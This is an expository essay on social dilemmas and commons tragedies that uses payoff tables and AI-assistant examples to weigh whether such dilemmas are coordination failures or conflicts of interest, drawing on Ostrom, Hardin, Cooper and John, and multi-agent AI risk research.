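# Social dilemmas and commons tragedies: coordination failure, conflict of interest, or both

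## The prisoner's dilemma, the commons and the games they are compared with

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do or are likely to do, yet all of them do better if all hold back. Two models dominate the study of social dilemmas. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The tragedy of the commons, which the biologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, is the ruin of a resource open to many users. Social scientists and biologists have studied both for decades, and AI researchers now do too, because software agents that act for different people can face the same dilemmas. Researchers still disagree about whether social dilemmas are coordination failures, conflicts of interest or something else.

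Suppose four AI assistants, each working for a different user, call the same online database. The database slows down for every caller when it receives more than a fixed number of requests a minute. An assistant that sends extra requests finishes its own user's job sooner, but the delay it causes falls on all four. So each assistant sends extra requests, the database slows down, and every user waits longer than if all four had kept to a modest rate.

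The database is a commons, or common-pool resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom defined the term in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (1990), as a resource system large enough that excluding users is costly, though not impossible, and whose units no one else can use once one user has taken them. Her examples include fishing grounds, irrigation canals and mainframe computers, whose units are the processing capacity users consume.

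The four users' waiting times suggest a failure to coordinate, since all four would have preferred a working service, but a single assistant's decisions suggest a conflict of interest, since every extra request served one user at the expense of the other three. Published taxonomies of AI risk split on the same point. The distinction matters because a shared rule about request rates could be enough if the assistants merely lacked a common plan, but if each assistant gains by breaking the rule, somebody has to enforce it.

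### The prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear

Two ideas from game theory make the disagreement precise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so any outcome off the frontier is wasteful.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R, here 3. If both defect, each gets the punishment P, here 1. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff T, here 5, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S, here 0. Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same game. In this table and those below, A's payoff comes first.

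| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium and the only one of its four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. The two outcomes in which only one player defects are unfair, but they are Pareto efficient because any change would leave the defector worse off.

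A player has two separate reasons to defect, greed and fear, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a measure of each. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, T minus R, which is 2 here. Fear is the loss that a player avoids by defecting against a defector, P minus S, which is 1. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) uses both terms for differences between payoffs, not for feelings or thought processes, so a program with no emotions can face both.

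In a single game between two rational players, the sizes of greed and fear make no difference, because the order of the payoffs already determines what each will do. Older research often combined the two into one number. For example, the psychologist Anatol Rapoport's index of cooperation divides R minus P by T minus S, which gives 0.4 for the game above and treats a point of greed and a point of fear as interchangeable. Kitts and colleagues doubted that the two are interchangeable when many agents play. They simulated a grid on which each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and then copies the most successful of them. They varied greed and fear separately, over a thousand runs for each setting, and found that the two affect the survival of cooperation in markedly different ways. This result comes from one model of imitation, but it is a reason to treat greed and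 fear separately.

### Three games beside it

Greed and fear also distinguish the games that writers most often compare with the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest, in which two drivers meet on a narrow road and must each pick a side, involves neither.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game. The drivers want exactly the same things, and both matching outcomes are Pareto efficient Nash equilibria. Neither driver could profit by tricking the other, but they can still collide if each guesses wrongly what the other will do.

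The stag hunt, also called the assurance game, goes back to a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch hares alone. A hunter who goes after hares does better if the other is not hunting them too.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Greed is now negative (3 minus 4), because a hunter loses by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag. Fear is still 1. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and a worse one where both hunt hares. With these numbers, a hunter should go for the stag only if they think the other is more likely than not to do the same. The four assistants would be in a stag hunt if extra requests gave no advantage while the database was answering promptly and helped only once a queue had formed.

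Chicken reverses the pattern. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves both crash.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Greed is 1 because driving on is better than swerving when the other driver swerves. Fear is minus 1 because swerving is better when the other driver won't yield. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver wants the other to do it. Two assistants face a similar situation if the database crashes outright unless at least one of them backs off.

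Machine-learning researchers commonly count the stag hunt and Chicken as social dilemmas too, a wider use of the term than the definition at the start. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), which extended these matrix games to simulated worlds where agents act over many steps, sorts the three games by motive: Chicken has greed, the stag hunt has fear, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses the same test, requiring that each agent prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and to being the sucker, and that there be greed, fear or both. An aside in Kitts and colleagues reverses the labels, calling the stag hunt the game without fear, which contradicts their own definitions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a study of how learning rules fare against each other, extends the word "conflict"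 to the whole family, describing the payoff orderings other than the prisoner's dilemma as "weaker forms of conflict".

### A commons with four agents

The overused commons extends the logic of the prisoner's dilemma to more than two agents. Suppose each of the four assistants decides whether to take one extra unit of the database's capacity. Each unit taken adds 4 to the taker's payoff, but the slowdown it causes subtracts 2 from every assistant's payoff, including the taker's. An assistant's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of the other three take a unit.

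| Others who take | Payoff if it takes | Payoff if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | −4 | −6 |

Taking a unit is better by 2 in every row, because the assistant collects the full 4 that the unit brings in and bears only 2 of the 8 that the group loses. If all four reason this way, each ends at minus 4, instead of the zero each would have had if no one had taken.

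A partial agreement can also help its members. If three assistants hold back and the fourth takes, the three end at minus 2 each, which is better than the minus 4 they would get if all four took. The free rider ends at plus 2, better than anyone would do under universal restraint, and each of the three could still improve its own result by 2 by taking too. An agreement between only two assistants gains them nothing, because each gives up 4 and saves 4.

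In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) describes herdsmen who share an open pasture. A herdsman who adds one more animal gains nearly +1, because he keeps the proceeds, and suffers only a fraction of −1, because all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. So he keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. Taken literally, though, his figures would leave the herdsmen as a group about where they began, because a private gain of nearly 1 almost cancels a total loss of 1. Ruin would require a shared loss well above the private gain, like the 8 against 4 above. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", by which he meant devices such as taxes and parking fines that most of the people affected accept.

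In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom traces the idea to before Hardin, through an 1833 sketch by William Forster Lloyd and H. Scott Gordon's 1954 analysis of fisheries. She also presents the usual version of Hardin's argument as a prisoner's dilemma. Two herders share a meadow. If each grazes half the animals the meadow can feed, each earns 10. If both graze as many animals as they can, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Greed and fear are both 1 in this version.

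Ostrom objected to how people used the model. The prisoners in the original story cannot change their situation, because they are in jail and the district attorney sets the terms, but herders and fishers often can change theirs. She argued that policymakers who took the metaphor literally concluded that only a central government or private ownership could save a commons, even though some communities had made and kept their own rules. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), a review of the research since Hardin, likewise holds that the tragedy's logic rests on assumptions about people's motives, the rules of use and the resource itself. Ostrom's encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the Commons* (2008) adds that users who can talk to one another often make rules that limit use. None of this refutes the arithmetic of the four-agent example, but it does raise the question of how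 often real commons have those payoffs.

### Conventions and binding institutions

Remedies fall into two broad types. One is a convention, a shared pattern of behaviour, such as driving on the left, that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do, so it needs no enforcement. In game-theoretic terms, a convention is a Nash equilibrium that everybody expects. Conventions can also work in the stag hunt, once the hunters trust each other to turn up, and even in Chicken. If the car going uphill has priority, the driver coming down gets the worse payoff but would still rather yield than crash.

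A convention of cooperating in a one-off prisoner's dilemma has no such support, because a player who expects the other to keep to it gains 2 by breaking it. Repeated play can change this, because a partner may respond to a defection in a later round. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for AI systems that work well with others, points out that the players in a prisoner's dilemma already know everything relevant, so better communication would not help them. A binding commitment by one player to cooperate if and only if the other does would solve the problem, because the other would then prefer to cooperate.

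A binding institution, such as a contract, a sanction, a mediator or an access rule, supplies that missing force by changing the payoffs or the available actions so that no one gains by breaking an agreement. Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish "soft" commitment devices, which alter incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options. For the four assistants, a surcharge on requests above a quota would be a soft device, and an access key that stops working at the quota would be a hard one.

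Ostrom worked through an imposed and a negotiated form of enforcement for her two herders. In the imposed one, an authority fines every overgrazer 2 units. A herder whose neighbor shows restraint now earns 10 by doing the same and 9 by overgrazing. If the neighbor overgrazes, restraint earns minus 1 and overgrazing minus 2, so restraint is the better choice either way. This assumes that the authority sees everything. She calculated that an authority that sometimes fines the wrong herder or misses an overgrazer must still get more than 75% of its decisions right, or both herders go back to overgrazing and pay fines as well. In the negotiated form, the herders write the contract themselves and hire someone to enforce it. This is worth doing as long as each herder's share of the fee stays below 10, the difference between what each earns under mutual restraint and under mutual overgrazing.

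An institution need not make cooperation the best choice in every case. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a penalty of 3 that falls only on a player who defects against a cooperator lowers the temptation payoff from 5 to 2, below the reward of 3. This removes greed but not fear, so the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a convention can sustain cooperation. A fine of 1.5 on every defector instead removes fear but leaves some greed (3.5 against 3), which turns the game into Chicken. A convention can therefore build on enforcement, and a sanction too weak to end a dilemma may still change which game the agents are playing.

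### Three questions

The games can now be compared on three points. Do the agents rank all outcomes alike? Do they all prefer some other outcome to the bad one they have reached? Is that preferred outcome a Nash equilibrium, so that it would last once they got there?

| Game and bad outcome | Identical preferences? | An outcome all prefer? | Is it an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a side of the road: the drivers choose differently | Yes | Yes, either match | Yes |
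| Stag hunt: both hunt hares | No, though both rank the joint stag hunt first | Yes, the joint stag hunt | Yes |
| Chicken: both drive on | No | Yes, all three others | Only when exactly one swerves |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both defect | No | Yes, mutual cooperation | No |
| Four-agent commons: all take | No | Yes, for example when nobody takes | No |

For both the prisoner's dilemma and the four-agent commons, the answers are no, yes, no. A framework that begins by asking whether the agents want the same things will classify both as conflict. If it draws the line strictly, it will also classify the stag hunt and Chicken as conflict, since all of these are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. Dafoe and colleagues place most strategic situations between pure common interest and pure conflict, so this question alone does not separate the prisoner's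 dilemma from similar games.

A framework that begins with the second question groups together outcomes that everyone would give up for another. This puts the prisoner's dilemma with the mismatched drivers, and "coordination failure" in its loose sense covers both. Economists often use the phrase more strictly, for agents stuck in the worse of several equilibria. In that sense the hare hunters suffer a coordination failure and the prisoners do not, because the prisoners have no better equilibrium to move to. The answer to the third question also determines whether a convention could keep the agents at the better outcome. Someone who starts from that question will use a fine or an access key to restrain the four assistants, while someone who stops at the second might settle for a published request rate.

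## The case for calling them coordination failures

People who call the overused commons a coordination failure start from what the agents agree on. In the four-assistant example, each user ends at minus 4 when every assistant takes an extra unit of capacity and at zero when none does, so all four prefer universal restraint to universal overuse. They got a slow database anyway, and this didn't require anyone to wish the others harm or misjudge the payoffs.

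The argument is strongest if we suppose that the same users had to pick one rule for all four assistants, either "everyone takes" or "no one takes". Each user, thinking only of their own waiting time, would pick restraint, because zero is better than minus 4. Their motives and the database are unchanged, but a single choice now settles what all four assistants do. If the same selfish preferences lead to a good result under one procedure and a bad result under another, it seems reasonable to blame the procedure for combining the choices. On this view there is little point in looking for a culprit, since any assistant could swap places with any other without changing the result.

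### Clashes between compatible goals

A version of this view appears in AI safety research. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists five ways in which interacting AI systems can harm their own goals. Manheim attributes all five to each system's use of a simplified model of the world that does not fully account for what the other systems will do. One of the five is coordination failure, in which agents "clash despite having potentially compatible goals".

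His main model of it is a contest over a fixed resource. Each agent spends some of its limited funds bidding for the resource, receives a share in proportion to its bid, and uses the rest of its funds to exploit that share. Heavy bidding is wasteful because bidding only moves the resource between agents, while exploiting it can create value.

Manheim doesn't specify how much value exploitation creates, so a worked example has to assume an amount. Suppose two assistants with 12 credits each compete for 10 hours of server time, and each can bid 1 or 4 credits. An assistant's output is the hours it wins multiplied by the credits it has left.

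| | B bids 1 | B bids 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A bids 1** | 55, 55 | 22, 64 |
| **A bids 4** | 64, 22 | 40, 40 |

If both assistants bid 1, each gets 5 hours and keeps 11 credits, for an output of 55. If both bid 4, each still gets 5 hours but keeps only 8 credits, so its output falls to 40. If each assistant values only its own output, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both bid 4.

The agents in Manheim's model are less selfish than that, because their goals depend on what everyone does with the resource. The weight each assistant puts on the other's output matters a great deal. This table gives one assistant's payoff under three weights.

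| Weight on the other's output | Both bid 1 | Bids 4 against 1 | Bids 1 against 4 | Both bid 4 | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 64 | 22 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Half | 82.5 | 75 | 54 | 60 | Stag hunt |
| Full | 110 | 86 | 86 | 80 | Common interest |

With half weight, each assistant does best by matching the other's bid, so they need only trust each other to bid low. With full weight, a low bid is always best, and an assistant overspends only if it misjudges what the other will do with its share. With these numbers, mutual low bidding is an equilibrium when the weight is above about 27%, and a low bid is best whatever the other assistant bids when the weight is above 75%.

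Manheim puts cases with differing goals and cases with identical goals under the same heading. His real-world example is research funding. Even if spending on every field benefits everyone, scientists who favour different fields compete for the same grants, and applying can take so much effort away from research that the result is a net loss. The phrase "potentially compatible goals" fits this example, but it also fits every row of the table above, including the row where each assistant would exploit the other if it could.

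He puts overfishing under a different heading, "accidental steering", in which several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In the model, all agents share a goal whose value rises with their combined activity up to a threshold and turns negative beyond it. Suppose three fishing fleets work in separate regions and the fish stock can sustain a total catch of 10. If each fleet catches 3, every fleet scores 9. If one fleet raises its catch to 5, the total reaches 11, the stock collapses and every fleet scores −11. Each fleet sees only its own waters, so none knows how close the total catch is to the limit.

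A shared tally of catches would solve this problem, since the fleets in the model want the same thing. Manheim says that real fishing groups are typically selfish, which makes matters worse. A tally might not be enough for them, because each fleet would rather the others made the cuts. He nevertheless calls the example a "type of coordination failure", so he uses the term for more than the cases he lists under that heading.

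### Stuck equilibria and multipolar traps

In discussing coordination failure, Manheim also mentions what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls "inadequate equilibria", bad situations that persist because nobody can improve them by acting alone. Manheim notes that escaping one can be hard even for agents who share goals.

An online marketplace is a simple example. Buyers use the old site because the sellers are there, and sellers use it because the buyers are there. When a better site opens, the first buyer to try it finds nothing for sale. Everyone would gain if they all moved on the same day, and once they had moved nobody would want to go back.

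Essays for a general audience often use a broader term, "multipolar trap". In a typical trap, competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they all value. One fish farmer on a shared lake stops filtering waste to save money, and the others do the same to keep up. None of them then has an advantage over the others, and the lake is polluted. An outsider with power over the whole lake could fix this at once, but no single farmer can. The prisoner's dilemma, arms races and competitive tax cuts all fit this description.

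The marketplace and the lake share that contrast between the views from outside and within, but they differ in what happens after the problem is fixed. A seller who has moved to the better site with everyone else has no reason to leave, but a farmer on a newly cleaned lake can still save money by switching off the filter. Calling both coordination problems draws attention to the waste they have in common and away from the temptation that only the farmer faces.

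AI researchers also use the phrase more narrowly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) applies "coordination failures" to agents that work at cross-purposes and produce results nobody intended, and contrasts these failures with collusion. A 2025 taxonomy by Lewis Hammond and colleagues calls a similar problem miscoordination, but classifies social dilemmas as conflict.

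### Dasdan's five conditions

The most explicit defence of the broad use comes from Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper by a single author, who discloses that he wrote it with AI assistance. He calls the prisoner's dilemma "the canonical coordination failure" and argues that long working hours and the race to develop AI share its structure. A situation is what he calls a structural tragedy if it meets five conditions:

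1. At least two independent decision-makers each control their own choice.
2. Each chooses between cooperating and defecting, and one agent's defection harms the others.
3. Defecting pays each agent more than cooperating, whatever the others do.
4. Every agent prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.
5. Structural barriers prevent enforcement, for example because no authority exists, nobody can verify what the agents do, or promises are not credible.

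Dasdan then proves that universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium, that no agent can gain by being the only one to deviate from it, that universal cooperation would be better for everyone, and that the bad outcome persists unless the structure changes. The first three results follow from the first four conditions, which amount to a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. The fourth follows almost by definition, since the fifth condition is that nothing can enforce cooperation.

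His evidence that the framework fits real cases is weaker. He checks ten cases, including commons, public goods, climate change and bank runs, against the five conditions and finds that each case meets all of them. He gives only a short verbal description of each case, except for his own two applications, working hours and AI.

Bank runs are a doubtful fit. Dasdan writes that a depositor benefits from withdrawing "if others might withdraw", and that everyone's money is safe if nobody panics. A depositor who expects the others to stay calm therefore has no reason to run. Withdrawing is not always the best choice, so the third condition fails. Like the stag hunt, a bank run involves fear but not greed. Dasdan allows for this in his proof, where he argues that without the third condition, universal cooperation could become a second equilibrium.

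### The stricter meaning in economics

Economists use "coordination failure" in a stricter sense that distinguishes games with both a good and a bad equilibrium from games whose only equilibrium is bad. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) studied why economies can settle at low levels of activity by analysing a game in which many agents each choose how much effort to make. They distinguished spillovers, where one agent's effort changes the others' payoffs, from strategic complementarities, where one agent's greater effort makes it worthwhile for the others to make more effort too.

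Spillovers alone make an equilibrium inefficient because agents ignore the effects of their choices on others, which Cooper and John treat as the familiar problem of externalities. Multiple symmetric equilibria also require complementarity, meaning that an agent's best effort rises with everyone else's over some range. In a symmetric equilibrium, an agent's best effort equals the effort everyone else makes. On a graph of best effort against others' effort, the curve can meet the line of equal effort more than once only if it slopes upwards somewhere. If there are several such equilibria and more effort by one agent always benefits the others, every agent prefers the equilibria with more effort. Cooper and John use "coordination failure" for an economy stuck in a lower-effort equilibrium.

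In a production model by the economist John Bryant, output depends on whoever works least. Suppose two workers each receive twice the smaller of their two efforts, minus their own effort. If both choose an effort of 1, each gets 1. A worker who alone raises their effort to 3 gets minus 1, because output doesn't rise. If both choose 3, each gets 3 and neither wants to cut back. The workers can therefore be stuck at 1 even though their interests don't conflict.

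The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the four-agent commons don't qualify as coordination failures, because each has only one equilibrium. In a separate paper, Cooper writes that agents in a coordination failure have no reason to change their behaviour, because each is already responding as well as possible to the others. The same is true of two defecting prisoners, but in a coordination failure the outcome the agents would prefer is also stable.

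The two kinds of waste can also occur together. Cooper and John show that in their general model with positive spillovers, even the best equilibrium leaves agents worse off than they would be if they all made more effort. Agents who escape a coordination failure in the strict sense may therefore still face an ordinary externality, which shared expectations would not remove.

### Is restraint jointly preferred?

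The broad view depends on the claim that restraint is the outcome all agents prefer. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is true only in comparison with mutual defection, because each player would get 5 instead of 3 by defecting while the other cooperated. Similarly, in the four-agent commons, a lone taker ends at plus 2, against zero under universal restraint. In the stag hunt, by contrast, the joint hunt is the best outcome for each hunter.

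Having the four database users choose a single rule hides this difference. The rule combines their decisions, but it also removes the option each of them likes best, which is to take while the others hold back. A rule that removes options is a binding institution, so the thought experiment shows that the users would all vote for one, but not that they could do without one.

Defenders of the broad view can reply that nobody can expect to keep the payoff of 5. If one player works out that defecting is better, so will the other, and both will end up with 1. Dasdan's proof supports part of this reply. It shows that any outcome in which somebody cooperates is unstable because the cooperator would gain by defecting, so an exploited player will not go on cooperating. If agents who reason alike must finish in the same position, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, and everyone prefers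 mutual cooperation.

The reply weakens the idea that the agents are pursuing realistic but opposed aims. It doesn't make restraint safe, because the argument that rules out lasting exploitation also rules out mutual cooperation. Either of two cooperators would gain 2 by defecting while the other still cooperates, and in a single game a player only needs to get the 5 once. Reasoning in the same way would solve the problem if one player's choice settled the other's, as it nearly would for two copies of a deterministic program given identical inputs. Otherwise, a player who becomes confident that the other will cooperate has, if anything, a better reason to defect.

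### Remedies

If agents fail only because they haven't coordinated their choices, the natural remedies are a communication channel, a shared standard and a common plan. These would work for the marketplace, for Bryant's workers and for the two bidders who give each other's output half weight. Once those bidders agree to bid 1, each does best by keeping the agreement as long as it trusts the other to keep it. The selfish bidders can make the same agreement, but either would raise its output from 55 to 64 by breaking it.

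Many who use the broad label know this and ask for more than communication. Dasdan holds that any agreement is unstable without enforcement. He accepts that repeated play can sustain cooperation among patient agents who can observe one another, but argues that the cases he considers don't meet these conditions. Manheim cites Ostrom's view that to limit overuse, people must notice the conflict and devise a reliable mechanism, but warns that agents can exploit such mechanisms. Writers on multipolar traps also tend to look for agreements that can be enforced, by means ranging from laws to shunning cheats.

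So what engineers investigate can depend on which definition of "coordination failure" they use. A team using Li and colleagues' definition would look for a message that one agent should have sent to another, while a team using Dasdan's would ask who can check what the agents do and what happens to one that breaks the agreement.

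## The case for calling them conflicts of interest

People who call the overused commons a conflict of interest start with what each agent gains by taking from it. In the four-assistant example, each extra unit an assistant takes helps its own user and harms the other three.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats social dilemmas and commons tragedies as conflicts of interest. The report describes what can go wrong when many AI agents interact and sorts the failures by the agents' goals.

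### Identical goals and symmetric goals

Hammond and colleagues begin by asking whether we want the agents to cooperate, as on a team, or to compete, as in a market. They call unwanted cooperation, such as price-fixing, collusion. When agents should cooperate and don't, the failure is miscoordination if they have the same goal and conflict if their goals partly differ.

Agents have the same goal only if they have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents competing for a prize that only one can win have symmetric goals, but each wants a different outcome. Teammates have the same goal if they care only about whether the team wins, but this is rare among humans, since each may also care about who scores the winning point. AI agents can have identical preferences more easily, for example when one person deploys several of them on a single task.

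This distinction answers one argument for the coordination label, that the four assistants could swap places without changing the result. Two people fighting over one coat could do the same, which shows that their goals are symmetric, but each still wants the coat for themselves.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting. Their examples include the depletion of a common natural resource, lawsuits, wars and races to the bottom on legislation. They list social dilemmas as the first instance of conflict, ahead of military uses and coercion. They also classify their case study of common resources as conflict, citing GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution.

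They note in a footnote that other writers often use "conflict" more narrowly. They chose the word over "cooperation failure" because miscoordination is a failure of cooperation too. They also leave out constant-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Every outcome of such a game is on the Pareto frontier, so the players have no joint gain to miss. Two agents dividing a fixed sum therefore can't be in conflict in this sense unless the bargaining itself uses up something they value.

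The definition gives an odd result when only one agent defects. If one assistant takes and three hold back, one user gains 2 and the other three lose 6 in total. The three can do better only if the taker does worse, so this outcome is on the frontier and doesn't count as conflict. If a second assistant also takes, the two takers end at zero and the other two at minus 4 each. This outcome does count, because universal restraint would be better for two users and worse for none. The first outcome would also count if the three could each pay the lone taker 1 to stop, because all four would then gain.

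### Why a shared plan leaves the motive in place

Hammond and colleagues describe an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later where to eat and cancel the rest. They call the stakes very low, but the example is useful because the usual remedies for a coordination failure do little to help.

Even if every assistant could see all the bookings, and every user knew that late cancellations leave tables empty while other people go without, a user who wants to choose between Thai and Italian at eight o'clock would still gain by holding both tables. If their assistant learned that others were booking everywhere, it would have a reason to book even earlier. If all the users agreed to reserve one table each and the others kept to the agreement, there would be plenty of free tables, and an assistant that broke it would have more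 to choose from than before.

An experiment in the same report produced a failure without this motive. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to make way for emergency vehicles, one by the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other by the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Because the researchers built the clash into the training, the figures don't measure how often such failures would happen on real roads. But neither model gained anything by blocking the emergency vehicle, and if they had agreed on a side beforehand, neither would have had a reason to break the agreement.

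Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one of them can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. The leader has no reason to lie, and the followers have no reason to deviate. The booking assistants have reason to do both. An assistant that promises to reserve one table does best if the others believe it and it then reserves ten. This is the strongest argument for the conflict label, since it explains why information and shared plans work for agents with the same preferences but fail for the booking assistants.

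It is less obvious who is in conflict with whom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common view is that the puzzle illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality. Hammond and colleagues similarly define a social dilemma as a situation where selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. On this reading, each diner is in conflict with a group that includes them and needn't have any particular rival. But the extra bookings also leave other people without a table, so the diners' interests conflict with one another's too.

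### Remedies and a forecast

The classification matters in practice because Hammond and colleagues list different research directions for each kind of failure. The right-hand column below shows what each direction might mean for the booking assistants.

| Failure | Direction | For the booking assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Communication | Tell one another which tables they plan to reserve |
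| Miscoordination | Norms and conventions | Follow an understood rule of one table per user |
| Miscoordination | Modelling other agents | Predict where others will want to eat |
| Conflict | Peer and pool incentives | Reward assistants that reserve only one table |
| Conflict | Establishing trust | Let others inspect an assistant's code before relying on its promise |
| Conflict | Equilibrium selection | Agree on a fair principle for sharing scarce tables |
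| Conflict | Cooperative dispositions | Train assistants to avoid waste |
| Conflict | Agent governance | Hold users responsible for what their assistants book |
| Conflict | Evidential reasoning | Hold back because similar assistants will probably choose alike |

The two lists overlap. In equilibrium selection, agents face several reasonable solutions and might each insist on a different one, and a convention can settle which one they use. Norms also appear among the incentive methods for conflict, and Hammond and colleagues say that norms designed to prevent miscoordination should be enforceable.

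Conflict is harder to remedy because the remedy must work on agents that don't want to change. Hammond and colleagues warn that when self-interested companies build agents independently, a remedy is unlikely to help if it requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm or requires someone to rewrite the agents' goals. This limits one of their own suggestions, giving agents cooperative dispositions, though they think it may still be feasible to train out some harmful tendencies, such as vengefulness or a habit of seeing every gain as someone else's loss. As for incentives, they reported in early 2025 that researchers had tested the learning methods mostly on simple agents in simple environments and hadn't really applied them to language models.

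Hammond and colleagues also make a forecast that depends on the classification. They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, except where decisions take a split second or where communication takes too many resources or would reveal private information. But conflict may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its user's interests against other people's.

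The restaurant example shows how this could happen. People could always have reserved a dozen tables for the same evening, but the tedium of telephoning a dozen restaurants discouraged them, which benefited everyone else. An assistant removes that tedium. Hammond and colleagues mention a similar risk with consumer services. If assistants constantly move their users to the best offer ("hyper-switching"), customers might withdraw their bank deposits fast enough to cause financial instability.

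But capability can also help. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could search a wider range of settlements than people can, monitor agreements or act as mediators. They write only that conflict "may" worsen, and they argue from incentives rather than from a measured trend. Their forecast about miscoordination seems safer, since agents with the same goal would all welcome better communication, while agents with different goals can use it to mislead one another.

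### The stag hunt and the size of a conflict

The stag hunt is harder to classify under this scheme than the prisoner's dilemma. The hunters' preferences are not identical, since each would rather desert than be deserted, and the outcome in which both hunt hares is not Pareto-optimal. On a strict reading, the stag hunt is therefore a conflict of interest.

However, Hammond and colleagues say that miscoordination can also occur in settings with "a substantial element of common interest", even if the agents' goals are not entirely the same. Their example is two self-driving cars on one road, where the harm from a collision would far outweigh the small gain from risky overtaking. The stag hunt seems to qualify too, since both hunters like the joint hunt best.

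But they don't say how much common interest counts as substantial. Consider a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3.1, 3, 1 and 0.9. Each player gains only 0.1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but each gets 2 less if both defect than if both cooperate. By the standard of the self-driving cars, this is nearly a game of common interest, yet two players who care only about their payoffs will both defect. If engineers treat this game as miscoordination and give the agents a way to talk, the agents can promise to cooperate and still have a reason to break the promise. Because the gain from defecting is so small, an institution could prevent it with a penalty slightly above 0.1.

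We can distinguish the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma more clearly by asking whether both players have the same favourite outcome. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) explains that Rapoport and Guyer used this test for their 1966 catalogue of 78 two-player games. In 21 "no-conflict" games, including the stag hunt, the players share a favourite outcome. The other 57, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, are conflict games. The test uses only the order of the payoffs, so it makes no difference whether the temptation to defect is 0.1 or 100.

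In *Conflict of Interest* (1970), the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a measure that does reflect size. Hausken describes it as the proportion of the players' joint demands that is infeasible, in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (2007). He applies it to games with two equilibria, but the calculation also works for the prisoner's dilemma.

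On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the players get 1 each if they reach no agreement, and neither can hope for more than 5. The possible joint demands therefore fill a square running from 1 to 5 on both axes, with an area of 16. Mutual cooperation can satisfy any pair of demands up to 3 each, which covers an area of 4. The remaining 12 is infeasible, so the conflict of interest is 12/16, or 0.75. If the players could also agree to choose between outcomes by lottery, they could satisfy more demands, and the figure would fall to about 0.58.

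In the stag hunt, both hunters can have their best payoff of 4 at once, so the conflict of interest is zero. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3.1, 3, 1 and 0.9, it is about 0.09. In general, when only the four outcomes themselves count, the measure for a prisoner's dilemma is

1 − ((R − P) / (T − P))²

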